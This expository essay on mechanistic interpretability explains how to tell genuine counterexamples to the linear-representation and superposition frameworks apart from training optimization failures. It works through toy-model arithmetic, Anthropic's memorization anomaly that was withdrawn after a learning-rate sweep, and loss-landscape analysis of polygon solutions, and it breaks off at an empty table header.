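# Separating genuine counterexamples to interpretability frameworks from training optimization failures

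## What would count as a counterexample, and what else could explain an anomaly

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers inside it. A training procedure sets those numbers, rather than a programmer, so researchers need some general idea of what to look for. An interpretability framework is a general claim about how networks represent or compute things, which researchers can use to make predictions about particular networks. A representation that does not match the prediction is an anomaly while its cause is unknown. It becomes a genuine counterexample only if it remains after researchers have checked the training, the task and the analysis, and if the framework cannot accommodate it.

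Many anomalies may come from optimization failures, in which training ends at a solution with clearly higher training loss than another solution the same network could reach. The inside of such a network can look strange for reasons that have little to do with whether the framework is right.

### How training works and where it stops

A neural network is a formula that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers, using adjustable numbers called weights. The training loss is a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones across the training examples. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss.

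The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient has one entry for each weight, and the entry gives the steepness with which the loss rises as that weight increases. At every step the procedure subtracts a multiple of the gradient from the weights:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The multiplier η is the learning rate, or step size. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia include a proof that, on a smooth loss, a small enough learning rate lowers the loss at every step until the gradient is zero. A large rate can raise the loss, because a long step can cross a valley and land higher on the far side. With a tiny rate, the run may end before the loss has fallen much. Since nobody can calculate the best rate for a real network in advance, careful researchers run a learning-rate sweep, training the same network at many rates and comparing the losses and the solutions.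 One such sweep led to the withdrawal of a published counterexample, which is the first case discussed below.

We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape, with the weights as the map coordinates. The global minimum is the lowest point. A local minimum is lower than everything near it, though there may be lower points elsewhere. A saddle is a flat spot from which the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, like the point (0, 0) on the surface x₁² − x₂². All three are critical points, meaning the gradient there is zero, so a run that is exactly at one does not move. Close to a saddle the gradient is small, so training can move slowly for many steps while the loss curve looks flat, as if training had finished.

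Training usually starts from random weights. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and a restart is a fresh run of the same network from a different seed. Notes from the University of Toronto illustrate why the starting point matters with a one-dimensional landscape in which two starting points lead downhill to two different minima, only one of them global. According to LMU Munich's *Optimization in Machine Learning*, small differences in the starting point or step size can lead to very different minima or prevent the run from converging.

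Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for most networks of substantial size, so anyone who blames an anomaly on optimization failure has to produce a solution with lower loss than the one training found. They can search for one with restarts or a hyperparameter sweep. They can also set the weights by hand to implement the predicted solution and compute its loss.

### Features as directions

Much of the argument about counterexamples concerns the framework that Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A feature, in this usage, is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French". Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for a given input. A list of 500 activations is a point in a 500-dimensional space. In a linear representation, every feature has its own direction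 in that space. The point for a French text about dogs is then the sum of a "French" arrow and a "dog" arrow, whose lengths depend on how strong each feature is.

The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions. In support, Elhage and colleagues pointed to findings such as the word-vector sum in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". They also argued that directions are a natural format because most of a network's computation consists of linear operations. They considered non-linear codes possible but generally inefficient.

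What could refute the hypothesis depends on how much it covers. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) separated a weak version, on which networks represent some or many of their features as directions, from a strong version, on which they represent all or the vast majority that way. He considered the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, because finding linear features, however many, doesn't show how the remaining features are represented. In a later review of the post, he wrote that he should have called the strong version wrong outright. No single anomaly can refute the weak version. One genuine counterexample, even in a tiny network, would refute the claim that networks represent all features as directions, but it would be only weak evidence against the claim that they represent the vast majority that way.

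The original definition had a second ambiguity. Chris Olah, one of the framework's originators, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that it had conflated the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Research on multidimensional features had prompted the clarification. Olah judged that most interpretability work could absorb such features with little change, but that a failure of mathematical linearity would send the field "back to the drawing board". A multidimensional feature therefore contradicts the 2022 wording but not the 2024 wording. The change may be an honest clarification of a loose definition, but it also shows that a framework's definition can change in response to evidence that contradicts it.

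The other half of the framework is superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting the feature directions overlap. A 500-dimensional space, for example, has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. Overlap causes interference, because reading off one feature also picks up a little of its neighbours. The interference is small when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because neighbours then seldom appear together. Superposition would also explain polysemantic neurons, which are single neurons that respond to several unrelated features.

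To show that this happens, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data whose true features they had chosen themselves. Their standard toy model squeezes n feature values x through a layer of m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights in which each column is one feature's direction. Wᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. Without the ReLU, the model does best by keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest.

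A network with two features to represent in a single dimension, and with its offsets at zero, can give the dimension to feature 1 (W = [1, 0]) or point the two features in opposite directions (W = [1, −1]). The second arrangement is called antipodal.

| Input | h for W = [1, −1] | Output for W = [1, −1] | Squared error for W = [1, −1] | Squared error for W = [1, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0 |
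| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The antipodal code makes no errors when at most one feature is present, but it does worse than the dedicated code when both are. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the exact tradeoff for features that are either 0 or 1 and are present independently with probability p. The dedicated code misses feature 2 whenever it occurs, for an average error of p, while the antipodal code gets both features wrong when both occur, for an average error of 2p². The antipodal code therefore has the lower average error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, its error is 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the dedicated code.

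### Five explanations for a failed prediction

Suppose a researcher expects superposition in this small network, trains it with p = 0.1, and finds W = [1, 0], with one feature missing. This result alone doesn't refute the framework, because the prediction that sparse features will share a dimension also relies on other assumptions. The researcher assumed that training had found a good solution, that the task was the intended one, and that the analysis could detect the structure if it was there.

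A hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is wrong, but not which part. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in physics in the early twentieth century, and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who later extended it to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied, astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and found Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a supposed planet they named Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the anomaly.

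In the two-feature network, optimization failure is easy to establish because the trained weights have a loss of 0.10, while the hand-built antipodal code has a loss of 0.02. Using the offset to fill in the missing feature's average value lowers the trained network's loss only to 0.09. If optimization failure explains the anomaly, better training will lower the loss, and the anomaly will disappear as the loss falls. A run that reaches a lower loss but still lacks the expected structure strengthens the case against the framework.

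The fault may instead lie in the task or the objective. For example, a bug might give errors on feature 2 an importance of 0.01. Dropping the feature would then give a loss of about 0.001, compared with about 0.010 for the antipodal code, so W = [1, 0] would be close to the best solution to the problem the researcher actually set. Better training would reproduce the anomaly more reliably, while correcting the importance would remove it.

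A flaw in the analysis can produce an apparent anomaly in a network that is exactly as predicted. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations. Shi and colleagues show that on the antipodal code the best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU explains 89 percent at p = 0.1 and approaches 100 percent as the features become rarer. Someone who relied on the linear probe could therefore report that the network had stored both features badly. Retraining would not remove this anomaly, because the weights are fine, but a better readout of the same weights would.

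Several different solutions may also share the same loss. If the two features have two dimensions, each can have its own neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but leaves this model's output and loss unchanged. A framework that predicted one feature per neuron would therefore be right on some seeds and wrong on others. Better training would not resolve this, because the loss does not favour either arrangement and restarts would keep producing different structures. The framework would need either a weaker prediction or an account of what, other than the loss, determines which structure appears.

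The remaining possibility is that the framework is false. If so, the anomaly should persist under better training, a corrected task and other methods of analysis, and it should appear in the lowest-loss networks anyone can find. A network built by hand with the structure the framework predicts should not reach a lower loss than those networks. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes a candidate counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, in which small networks encode a token's position by magnitude instead of direction.

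Better training alone therefore does little more than separate optimization failure from the other explanations. An anomaly that persists could still come from the task or the analysis, and researchers have to rule those out by other means. Physicists use this same procedure of eliminating the plausible sources of error and the alternative explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* calls it the Sherlock Holmes strategy and lists it among the ways they come to trust a result.

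Interpretability researchers have not always considered the training run as a possible cause of an anomaly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a broad review of the field, names two responses to a failed hypothesis, which are to find a better way to break the network into parts or to improve the account of what the parts do. This is reasonable for someone who wants to explain one particular network, since its weights need explaining however training arrived at them. The quality of the training run matters when the network is used as evidence about networks in general.

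### Two objections to blaming the training

A framework can survive any anomaly if its defenders can blame optimization failure, and no finite number of restarts proves that a better solution does not exist. Smith noted in the discussion under his post that one could also rescue the feature hypothesis with a vaguer definition of "feature", and called this a common move.

Proposing Neptune was a reasonable way to defend Newtonian gravity because astronomers could look for the planet, and they found it. An appeal to optimization failure can be tested in the same way, by finding a solution with lower loss and the predicted structure. Until someone finds one, the appeal is a conjecture, and after a serious search has failed it starts to lose credibility, as the proposed planet Vulcan did when astronomers could not find it.

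The objection also applies to results that nobody questioned. *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* describes a choice that physicists face between judging a result significant and calling for more scrutiny of the equipment. If only unwelcome results get that scrutiny, the framework will look better supported than it is. Some of the founding evidence for superposition came from selected runs. For each model shown in one set with ten features and five neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks and displayed the one with the lowest loss. To get clean pictures of five features in two dimensions, where they found gradient descent surprisingly hard to use, they fitted each model several times and kept the best. They reported both choices and wrote that typical solutions in the ten-feature models were often similar to the best ones.

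Selecting runs by loss is defensible because it does not depend on whether the chosen run looks like the prediction. But a researcher who accepts the best of 1,000 runs as confirmation should treat an anomaly the same way, rather than judge the framework by the first tidy or untidy run. Positive results can be just as fragile. When members of Anthropic's interpretability team tried to reproduce a key result from one of their early papers, about word patterns readable directly from the weights of a small language model, they found it unexpectedly sensitive to details of training. In their best runs, roughly 25 to 75 percent of the entries were interpretable. They warned that below about 10 percent, one may be "interpreting" mirages.

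The other objection is that an anomalous network can be a counterexample even if it is suboptimal. Developers seldom know how far their networks are from the lowest reachable loss, and retraining a large model hundreds of times to find out would take too much compute. If a framework is about networks as people actually train them, it has to describe the ones stuck at poor solutions too. For example, if 95 of 100 ordinary runs ended in the anomalous solution and five reached a better one with the predicted structure, the framework would describe the best solution correctly but be wrong about nearly all the networks that training produces.

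Whether the objection succeeds depends on the kind of claim being tested. Work on superposition includes claims about which codes are better and claims about what training produces. The comparison between 0.02 and 0.10 is of the first kind, so a badly trained network is no evidence against it. Elhage and colleagues made a claim of the second kind when they suggested that the networks we observe in practice are, in some sense, noisy simulations of larger and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues separate the question of which geometries are possible from the question of which ones training reaches. A defender who sets an anomaly aside because the network's loss is too high has limited the framework to well-optimized networks, and then needs some reason to think that the networks people care about are well optimized.

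## A toy model between memorizing and generalizing: a counterexample withdrawn after a learning-rate sweep

In January 2023, researchers at Anthropic reported an anomaly in the toy model that had supported the idea of superposition, and they worried that it might be a genuine counterexample to their framework. Six months later, after varying the learning rate and finding solutions with lower training loss, they concluded that optimization failure had produced the anomaly. The sweep also implied that some of the tidy networks in the original paper had not reached the lowest training loss, which complicates that conclusion.

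### Polygons of examples and pentagons of features

The 2022 experiments trained the toy model on an endless supply of fresh examples, so it had nothing to memorize. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained it on fixed datasets instead to learn what memorization looks like inside a network. Language models ought to be able to recite the Bible or the US constitution, yet interpretability researchers had mostly explained the parts of networks that follow general rules. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of its authors described the pessimistic possibility that memorization is too messy for anyone ever to understand cleanly.

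In superposition, features can share dimensions with little interference when they seldom occur together. Two training examples never occur together, because the network processes them one at a time, so a network might treat each memorized example as a feature and pack many of them into a few dimensions. Chris Olah predicted that the toy model would do this, and Tom Henighan tuned the training until the effect appeared.

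Each training example was a list of 10,000 feature values. A value was zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a typical example had about ten active features. The researchers rescaled every example to length 1, which makes memorizing easier. Rescaling also gives the loss a reference point, since a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of exactly 1.

The network had the same formula as before. In most of the experiments, its compressed layer, the hidden vector h, had only two dimensions so that the researchers could draw it. They trained the network for 50,000 steps, each using the full dataset, with AdamW. This variant of gradient descent adapts the step size for each weight and slightly shrinks the weights at each step. The learning rate rose to 0.001 over the first 2,500 steps and then fell gradually to zero.

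With small datasets, the feature directions in W showed no readable pattern, but the hidden vectors h of the T training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. With large datasets, the directions of five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995 features.

Ignoring most features isn't in itself a sign that training failed. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same kind of model with 10,000 equally important features and unlimited data, and found that narrow networks represent only some of them. The width needed to represent them all grows roughly as k log(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the number active at once. With ten active features out of 10,000, this comes to about 70 dimensions, up to a constant factor, so a network with two dimensions is far too narrow.

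At intermediate dataset sizes, neither the features nor the examples formed a recognizable shape. Henighan and colleagues described this range only as "messier and harder to interpret".

### Measuring what gets a dimension

To follow the change from one arrangement to the other, Henighan and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each example had to itself. For example i, with hidden vector hᵢ, the measure is

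Dᵢ = |hᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here |hᵢ| is the length of example i's hidden vector, and ĥᵢ is the unit vector in the same direction. The sum adds the squared component of every example's hidden vector along ĥᵢ, including example i's own. An example whose hidden vector is orthogonal to all the others has dimensionality 1. Two examples whose hidden vectors have equal length and opposite directions, and are orthogonal to all the others, have dimensionality 1/2 each. If T hidden vectors in two dimensions point from the origin to the corners of a regular polygon, the squared cosines of their angles with ĥᵢ add up to T/2, so each example has dimensionality 2/T.

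The same formula works for features if the columns of W replace the hidden vectors. Each feature in an ideal pentagon then has a value of 2/5. Shi and colleagues point out that the values for all the features can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so they can be read as shares of a fixed total. A perfect pentagon reaches the limit of two. In the trained networks, the five large features were somewhat below 2/5, probably because the other 9,995 each had a little length and together added noticeably to the sum.

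In the small-data networks, the examples' values were close to 2/T and every feature had a small value. In the large-data networks, five features had large values. The values in between need careful interpretation, because even a perfect polygon of 5,000 examples would give each example only 0.0004. A low value therefore indicates disorder only if it differs from 2/T. The measure also describes only geometry, not how accurately the network reconstructs its inputs.

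The researchers also tracked the test loss, the loss on new examples, averaging over four random datasets of each size. It rose as the networks left the memorizing arrangement and fell again once they learned features, a pattern called double descent. The rise is surprising because more data normally helps. This pattern may have made the disorder in the middle look like a natural part of the transition.

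### Warning signs in the first experiments

The January paper contained hints that training was unreliable. Henighan and colleagues wrote that the number of steps, the full-dataset updates and the falling learning rate all seemed important to their results. They suspected that two-dimensional hidden spaces made optimization harder. To avoid local minima in some experiments, they trained several seeds and kept the one with the lowest training loss. They noted that these sensitivities were much weaker with more than three hidden dimensions.

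Even in the memorizing regime, where the theory worked best, Olah and Henighan described networks that had arranged their examples on two circles of different sizes and apparently failed to merge them. At 10,000 examples, some networks briefly learned the general features, then lost them before training ended. If the pentagon had been the best solution at that size, a run that was optimizing well would probably have stayed there.

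Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, replicated the two-dimensional experiments and found the same sequence of arrangements, but at different dataset sizes. His networks left the tidy memorizing arrangement at about 100 examples, compared with about 700 in the original, and began to learn general features at about 20,000, compared with 5,000. The results differed most in the test loss between those points, which reached 5,000 in his runs and about 1.01 in the original. A network that outputs only zeros has a loss of 1, so the original networks did slightly worse than that on new examples, while his did thousands of times worse.

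Jermyn repeated his runs and the differences persisted. The original team answered that some hyperparameter must differ, but that they cared whether the transition existed and were not very concerned about where it fell. That was a reasonable answer for their claim about double descent. But if two groups train what they believe to be the same model on the same kind of data and get such different results, at least one of them has probably not found the lowest loss. A researcher interpreting the middle networks as evidence about representation needed to know which group's runs had fallen short.

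Other checks made the results look more robust than they were. In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student at the University of Tübingen, reduced the number of features to 1,000 and the sparsity to 0.99. He found the same sequence of arrangements at dataset sizes ten times smaller, and the switch from memorizing to generalizing happened at the same point across seeds. He also confirmed that the learning-rate schedule made a difference. Agreement across seeds shows that a training procedure is consistent, but not that it finds the lowest loss, because the same learning rate can cause every run to miss a better solution.

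Henighan and colleagues had considered whether optimization trouble or the use of only two dimensions might explain the double descent, and rejected both explanations because double descent also appeared in wider networks. That argument addresses the rise and fall of the test loss but leaves open whether the two-dimensional networks in the middle were near their lowest training loss.

### What the learning-rate sweep found

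Jermyn, Olah and Henighan returned to the middle regime in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*. By then they described it as a possible counterexample, because they could not tell whether the networks there represented linear features in superposition. They trained models at various learning rates and compared the training losses.

Memorizing had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, above which the solution with general features did better. The original networks had stopped memorizing cleanly at less than a hundredth of that size, so the disorder between those two sizes came largely from training. The researchers concluded that their framework could fully account for the model after all.

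The memorizing solution did change as the dataset grew. Up to roughly 1,000 examples, the hidden vectors represented individual examples. Beyond that, the network increasingly memorized clusters of examples with shared features. The researchers attributed this to correlations between examples. Examples in small datasets are mostly at right angles to one another, which allows exact memorization, but the overlaps in larger datasets make it impossible. Two random examples share an active feature about 1 percent of the time, so each example overlaps with about one other in a dataset of 100 and about ten in a dataset of 1,000. The overlaps are small, but they begin well before 1,000 examples, which may partly explain why Jermyn's earlier runs became disordered at about 100.

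The note does not explain why the learning rate mattered so much. One possible reason is the distance the weights have to travel. As a polygon gains corners, neighbouring examples get closer in angle, and the network needs longer hidden vectors to tell them apart. Exact memorization of T examples at right angles requires

|h|² × (1 − cos(2π/T)) ≥ 1

which for large T means a length of about T/4.4, or 225 for 1,000 examples. In the January schedule, the learning rates of all 50,000 steps add up to 25, and with AdamW this is roughly the farthest that any one weight can move. Hidden vectors could then reach a length of about 100 at most. This is a rough estimate and can't be the whole explanation, because the hidden vectors in the January networks were longest at around 30 examples and became shorter after that. It does show how a learning rate that works for small datasets could put the best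 solution for larger ones out of reach.

### How to read a sweep

A sweep produces one trained network for each combination of dataset size, learning rate and seed. The simplest way to use these networks is to plot the lowest training loss at each dataset size. This excludes runs in which training plainly failed, whatever their weights look like.

The next step is to sort the networks by the kind of solution they found and plot the lowest loss for each kind as its own curve. Here, researchers can use the dimensionality measure to sort them. If every run at some size ends in the same kind of solution, a researcher can often extend the other curve by starting training from a network of the missing kind, trained at a neighbouring size. The best kind of solution changes at the size where the curves cross.

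The following numbers are invented to show the procedure. Suppose a researcher has been using one default learning rate and then sweeps over many.

| Dataset size | Lowest loss, memorizing | Lowest loss, generalizing | Loss at the default rate | Solution at the default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Memorizing |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Unreadable |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Generalizing |
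| 1,000,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Generalizing |

At the default learning rate alone, the network seems to pass through a strange phase at 10,000 examples. In the sweep, a memorizing network reaches a loss of 0.30 there, less than half that of the unreadable network trained at the default rate, so the unreadable network is poor evidence about what the best solution looks like. The loss curves for memorizing and generalizing cross between 100,000 and 1,000,000 examples, at around 316,000 if we draw straight lines on a logarithmic scale. The lowest loss rises by 0.20 for every tenfold increase in data until the crossing, where its slope drops abruptly to zero without a jump in the loss itself.

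In the column for the default rate, the loss falls from 0.65 to 0.60 as the dataset grows from 10,000 to 100,000 examples. The researcher could have noticed this sign of failed optimization before running the sweep. Averaged over random datasets, the lowest possible training loss cannot fall when examples are added. The best weights for 1,001 examples have an average loss equal to the mean of their losses on every subset of 1,000, and the best weights for each subset do at least as well on that subset. So if the average training loss falls as the dataset grows, some of the runs with less data must have missed a better solution.

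A sudden jump in the plotted loss is also suspicious. Ziyin and Ueda (2022) proved in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* that the lowest possible loss of a finite-depth network can't jump as a setting such as the strength of weight decay varies smoothly. They attributed the jumps seen in practice to gradient-based training getting trapped in local minima. The theorem does not apply directly to dataset size, which changes in whole examples, but adding one example to 100,000 should hardly change the lowest average loss.

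Ziyin and Ueda call a transition first-order when the lowest loss is continuous but its slope jumps. The term comes from physics, where the standard example is the change between water and vapour. Anthropic reported such a jump in slope, with the loss itself continuous, at about 500,000 examples. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023) describes the general pattern, in which two separate minima exist before the transition and their values cross at the transition. According to *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), both minima can remain stable against small changes, so training can settle in either one on both sides of the crossing.

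The same toy model also has continuous transitions. When Guo and colleagues increased the width of their networks, the share of features they represented rose continuously until it reached all of them. At a continuous transition, training has no distant rival solution to get stuck in, so a sweep would not be expected to reveal two crossing curves. A researcher who finds an odd network near a transition therefore has to check whether the transition is continuous before blaming the training.

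### Lower loss and cleaner features

At the middle sizes here, better training produced a network that memorized, not the cleaner network that the usual argument from optimization failure assumes. If memorizing has the lowest training loss up to 500,000 examples, then the networks that learned a pentagon of features at 10,000 or 100,000 examples had not reached the lowest training loss either. The January experiments found such networks from 5,000 examples upward, and Jermyn's replication found them from 20,000. The standard that disqualified the unreadable networks should therefore disqualify many of the pentagon networks too. Anthropic's July note does not draw this conclusion, although it follows from the result.

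Comparing how much each strategy lowers the loss makes it less surprising that memorizing wins for so long. Each feature accounts on average for one ten-thousandth of an example's squared length, so a network that rebuilds five features perfectly and outputs zeros for the rest lowers the loss only from 1 to 0.9995. A network that reproduces K of the T examples perfectly and outputs zeros for the others lowers it to 1 − K/T. With 10,000 examples, memorizing five of them lowers the loss as much as representing the whole pentagon does, and with 500,000 examples, it takes 250. This estimate ignores what either network can gain by using its offsets to fill in average values, but it shows roughly how little a network gains from representing five features out of 10,000.

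It also suggests that the crossing at 500,000 is hard to locate precisely. Both solutions would have a loss of about 0.999 there, and in this simple calculation an error of 0.0005 could move the crossing by a factor of two. Such small differences matter much less for the broader finding that memorizing has the lower loss at sizes such as 10,000.

The sweep also changes the interpretation of another January result. Jermyn had asked what determines the dataset size at which networks begin to learn general features. Changing the weight decay had no visible effect, but when he changed the sparsity, networks learned general features once each feature had appeared roughly ten times in the dataset, which means 10,000 examples at a sparsity of 0.999. At the crossing in the sweep, each feature appears about 500 times. The threshold of ten appearances therefore seems to describe when training switches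 to general features under one set of hyperparameters, and the dataset size at which those features become the best way to lower the training loss is about 50 times larger.

On new examples, the ranking is reversed. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter questioned whether the memorizing solution really generalizes less. The commenter argued that with fewer examples than features, treating each example as a unit explains the data just as well with fewer parts, and the network can't determine which process generated the data. One author agreed that this might be a reasonable hypothesis from so little data, but replied that only the solution with general features had done better than chance on new examples. When training finds the pentagon at 100,000 examples, it therefore produces the solution most people would want, even though it fails at the objective it was given.

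This can happen for reasons that a learning-rate sweep would not reveal. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) studied networks trained to predict a linear function from noisy data. They proved, under restrictive assumptions, that with small initial weights and enough examples, training ends near the ordinary least-squares line however wide the network is. A sufficiently wide network could reach zero training loss by fitting every example, including the noise, but its neurons line up in a few directions early in training and never regain the variety needed to do so. The trained network has a higher training loss than one that fits every example, but a much lower test loss.

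In Boursier and Flammarion's experiments, networks with 10,000 neurons and five inputs stopped fitting the noise at around 3,000 examples, and smaller and smaller learning rates did not restore the exact fit. Someone who looked only at the results of this sweep might have concluded that the smooth solution had the lowest training loss. They could rule this out because they knew from a separate mathematical argument that an exact fit existed, so even the best network in a sweep may be suboptimal.

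The pentagons at 100,000 examples no longer support the framework as evidence about which solution is best, but the memorizing networks do. The pentagons and the unreadable networks are still evidence about what ordinary training produces. Shi and colleagues make a related point about the diagrams of superposition in the 2022 paper, which show the solutions that training reached but do not establish that these were the best available.

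### How much the sweep settles

The strongest evidence against the counterexample is that the researchers found networks with lower training loss at the same dataset sizes and could describe what those networks were doing. The original case was also weak. It rested on networks that nobody could interpret, with no proposal for what they might be representing instead of linear features, so little of it remained once the better-trained networks could be interpreted.

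The word "fully" in their conclusion is harder to justify. The framework can accommodate the memorizing networks only if an individual example counts as a feature, and the networks trained on between 1,000 and 500,000 examples only if a cluster of examples does. Treating an example as a feature has independent support, because Olah predicted the polygons before anyone had seen them. The clusters, however, were discovered during the sweep. Counting them as features is a natural extension, since grouping examples by a shared feature is a step towards representing that feature, but it also loosens the definition of a feature, the kind of rescue Smith called a common move. The note also mentions "triangles" formed by examples in the clustered solutions, without explaining them.

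Anthropic introduced the collection by asking readers to treat its results like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting. The text of the short note does not list the learning rates, the number of seeds or the losses reached, so a reader can't check how large the gap between the solutions was or how consistently the better one appeared. It also doesn't identify which difference in hyperparameters caused the disagreement between Jermyn's replication and the original. In hindsight, we might expect the later onset of general features in his runs if training came closer to the lowest loss, but the earlier onset of disorder suggests the opposite.

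No one appears to have published a replication of the sweep. Hobbhahn repeated the January results using the original schedule, without searching for lower training losses. The people who concluded that the anomaly did not count against the framework were among those who had proposed it, though they had also reported the anomaly themselves. The experiment takes little compute by current standards, so an outside group could repeat it with a grid of learning rates and publish every loss.

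Jermyn, Olah and Henighan blamed the failure on the small number of hidden dimensions and expected it to be much less common in realistic models. The January remark that networks with more than three dimensions trained more reliably supports this explanation, though it came from the same model and the same team. The explanation also implies, independently of the sweep, that two-dimensional networks should often get stuck even on problems whose best solution is known exactly.

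## Polygons in a two-dimensional toy model: what restarts and the loss landscape show

Fitting six features into a two-dimensional hidden space is close to such a problem. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) derives an exact formula for the toy model's loss and uses it to find solutions where training can settle. A researcher can therefore identify the solution a trained network has reached and calculate how much lower its loss could have been, which nobody could do for the unreadable networks trained on finite datasets.

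The formula applies to the sparsest possible data, in which every input has exactly one active feature, whose strength is random between 0 and 1. Because two features are never active together, the only interference is leakage from the active feature into its neighbours' outputs. The network has 18 parameters, made up of two coordinates for each of the six feature directions and six biases.

### Why regular polygons are critical points

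In a regular polygon, the feature directions have the same length and are separated by equal angles. Turning one slightly towards a neighbour increases the leakage on that side and reduces it by the same amount on the other, so the loss stays the same to first order.

Symmetry does not determine the lengths and biases. Longer directions strengthen a feature's own output but also its leakage, and a negative bias zeroes out weak leakage but also weak features. At a critical point, the slopes of the loss with respect to the shared length and the shared bias must both be zero, which gives two equations in two unknowns. Chen and colleagues found solutions for polygons with four to eight corners. For larger polygons with one corner per feature, they found none for any number of corners from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of four. A regular nine-sided polygon is therefore not a critical point of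 this kind.

The pentagon has directions of length 1.170 and biases of −0.282. A feature at full strength produces an output of 1.09 in its own place and 0.14 in each neighbour's, and the ReLU sets the other outputs to zero. The hexagon has longer directions (1.321) and lower biases (−0.618), but its neighbouring directions are closer together, so the output in each neighbour's place rises to 0.25.

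With six features, a pentagon leaves one of them without a direction. The missing feature is active in a sixth of the inputs, and its squared strength averages one third when active, so leaving it out adds 1/18, or 0.0556, to the loss. The errors on the other five add 0.0132, for a total of 0.0688. A hexagon represents all six features, and although they are more crowded, their combined error is lower, at 0.0482. The pentagon's loss falls by 0.0069 if the network uses the sixth feature's spare bias to always output 1/12, the feature's average value.

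| Solution | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| Pentagon with one positive spare bias | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

These are three of the 18 families of critical points that Chen and colleagues list for six features. The hexagon has the lowest loss of the 18 and is the best known solution, but Chen and colleagues do not claim to have found every critical point, so they have not proved that it is the best possible.

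### The local learning coefficient and the amount of data

The local learning coefficient measures how precisely a network's weights must be set to keep its loss close to that of a given solution. Around the solution is a region of weight settings where the loss exceeds the solution's by less than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When ε becomes 100 times smaller, the region around the pentagon shrinks by a factor of 10¹⁴ and the region around the hexagon by a factor of 10¹⁷.

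For the three solutions in the table, λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. At the hexagon, the loss rises in 17 of the 18 directions, because only rotating the whole figure leaves it unchanged. The pentagon has three more directions that leave the loss unchanged, because its unused feature can have any negative bias and any sufficiently short vector without affecting the output. Setting that bias to 1/12 removes this freedom and raises λ to 8.5, the same as at the hexagon.

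The coefficient matters in Bayesian inference, which does not pick a single setting of the weights but spreads probability over all of them. A setting gets more probability if it fits the data well and if it was plausible beforehand, according to a distribution called the prior. A whole region can therefore have a high probability either because its best point fits very well or because it contains many settings that fit fairly well. The negative logarithm of the region's total, apart from a constant that all regions share, is its free energy. For n training examples it is approximately

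F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss at the solution and log is the natural logarithm. The region with the lower free energy has more probability. Compared with the pentagon, the hexagon gains 0.02055n from its lower loss and pays 1.5 log n for its higher coefficient. The gain grows in proportion to the data and the penalty much more slowly, so the pentagon has the lower free energy up to about 445 examples and the hexagon after that.

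This formula leaves out several terms. One depends on each region's prior probability, another grows only as log log n, and the rest stay bounded as the data grow. Chen and colleagues combined them into one constant per solution, which they estimated from the prior alone. Their prior gives small weights higher probability, and the constant is half the sum of the squared weights, or 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon. Including these constants moves the crossing to 601 examples.

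| Examples | Pentagon, short formula | Hexagon, short formula | Pentagon, with constant | Hexagon, with constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
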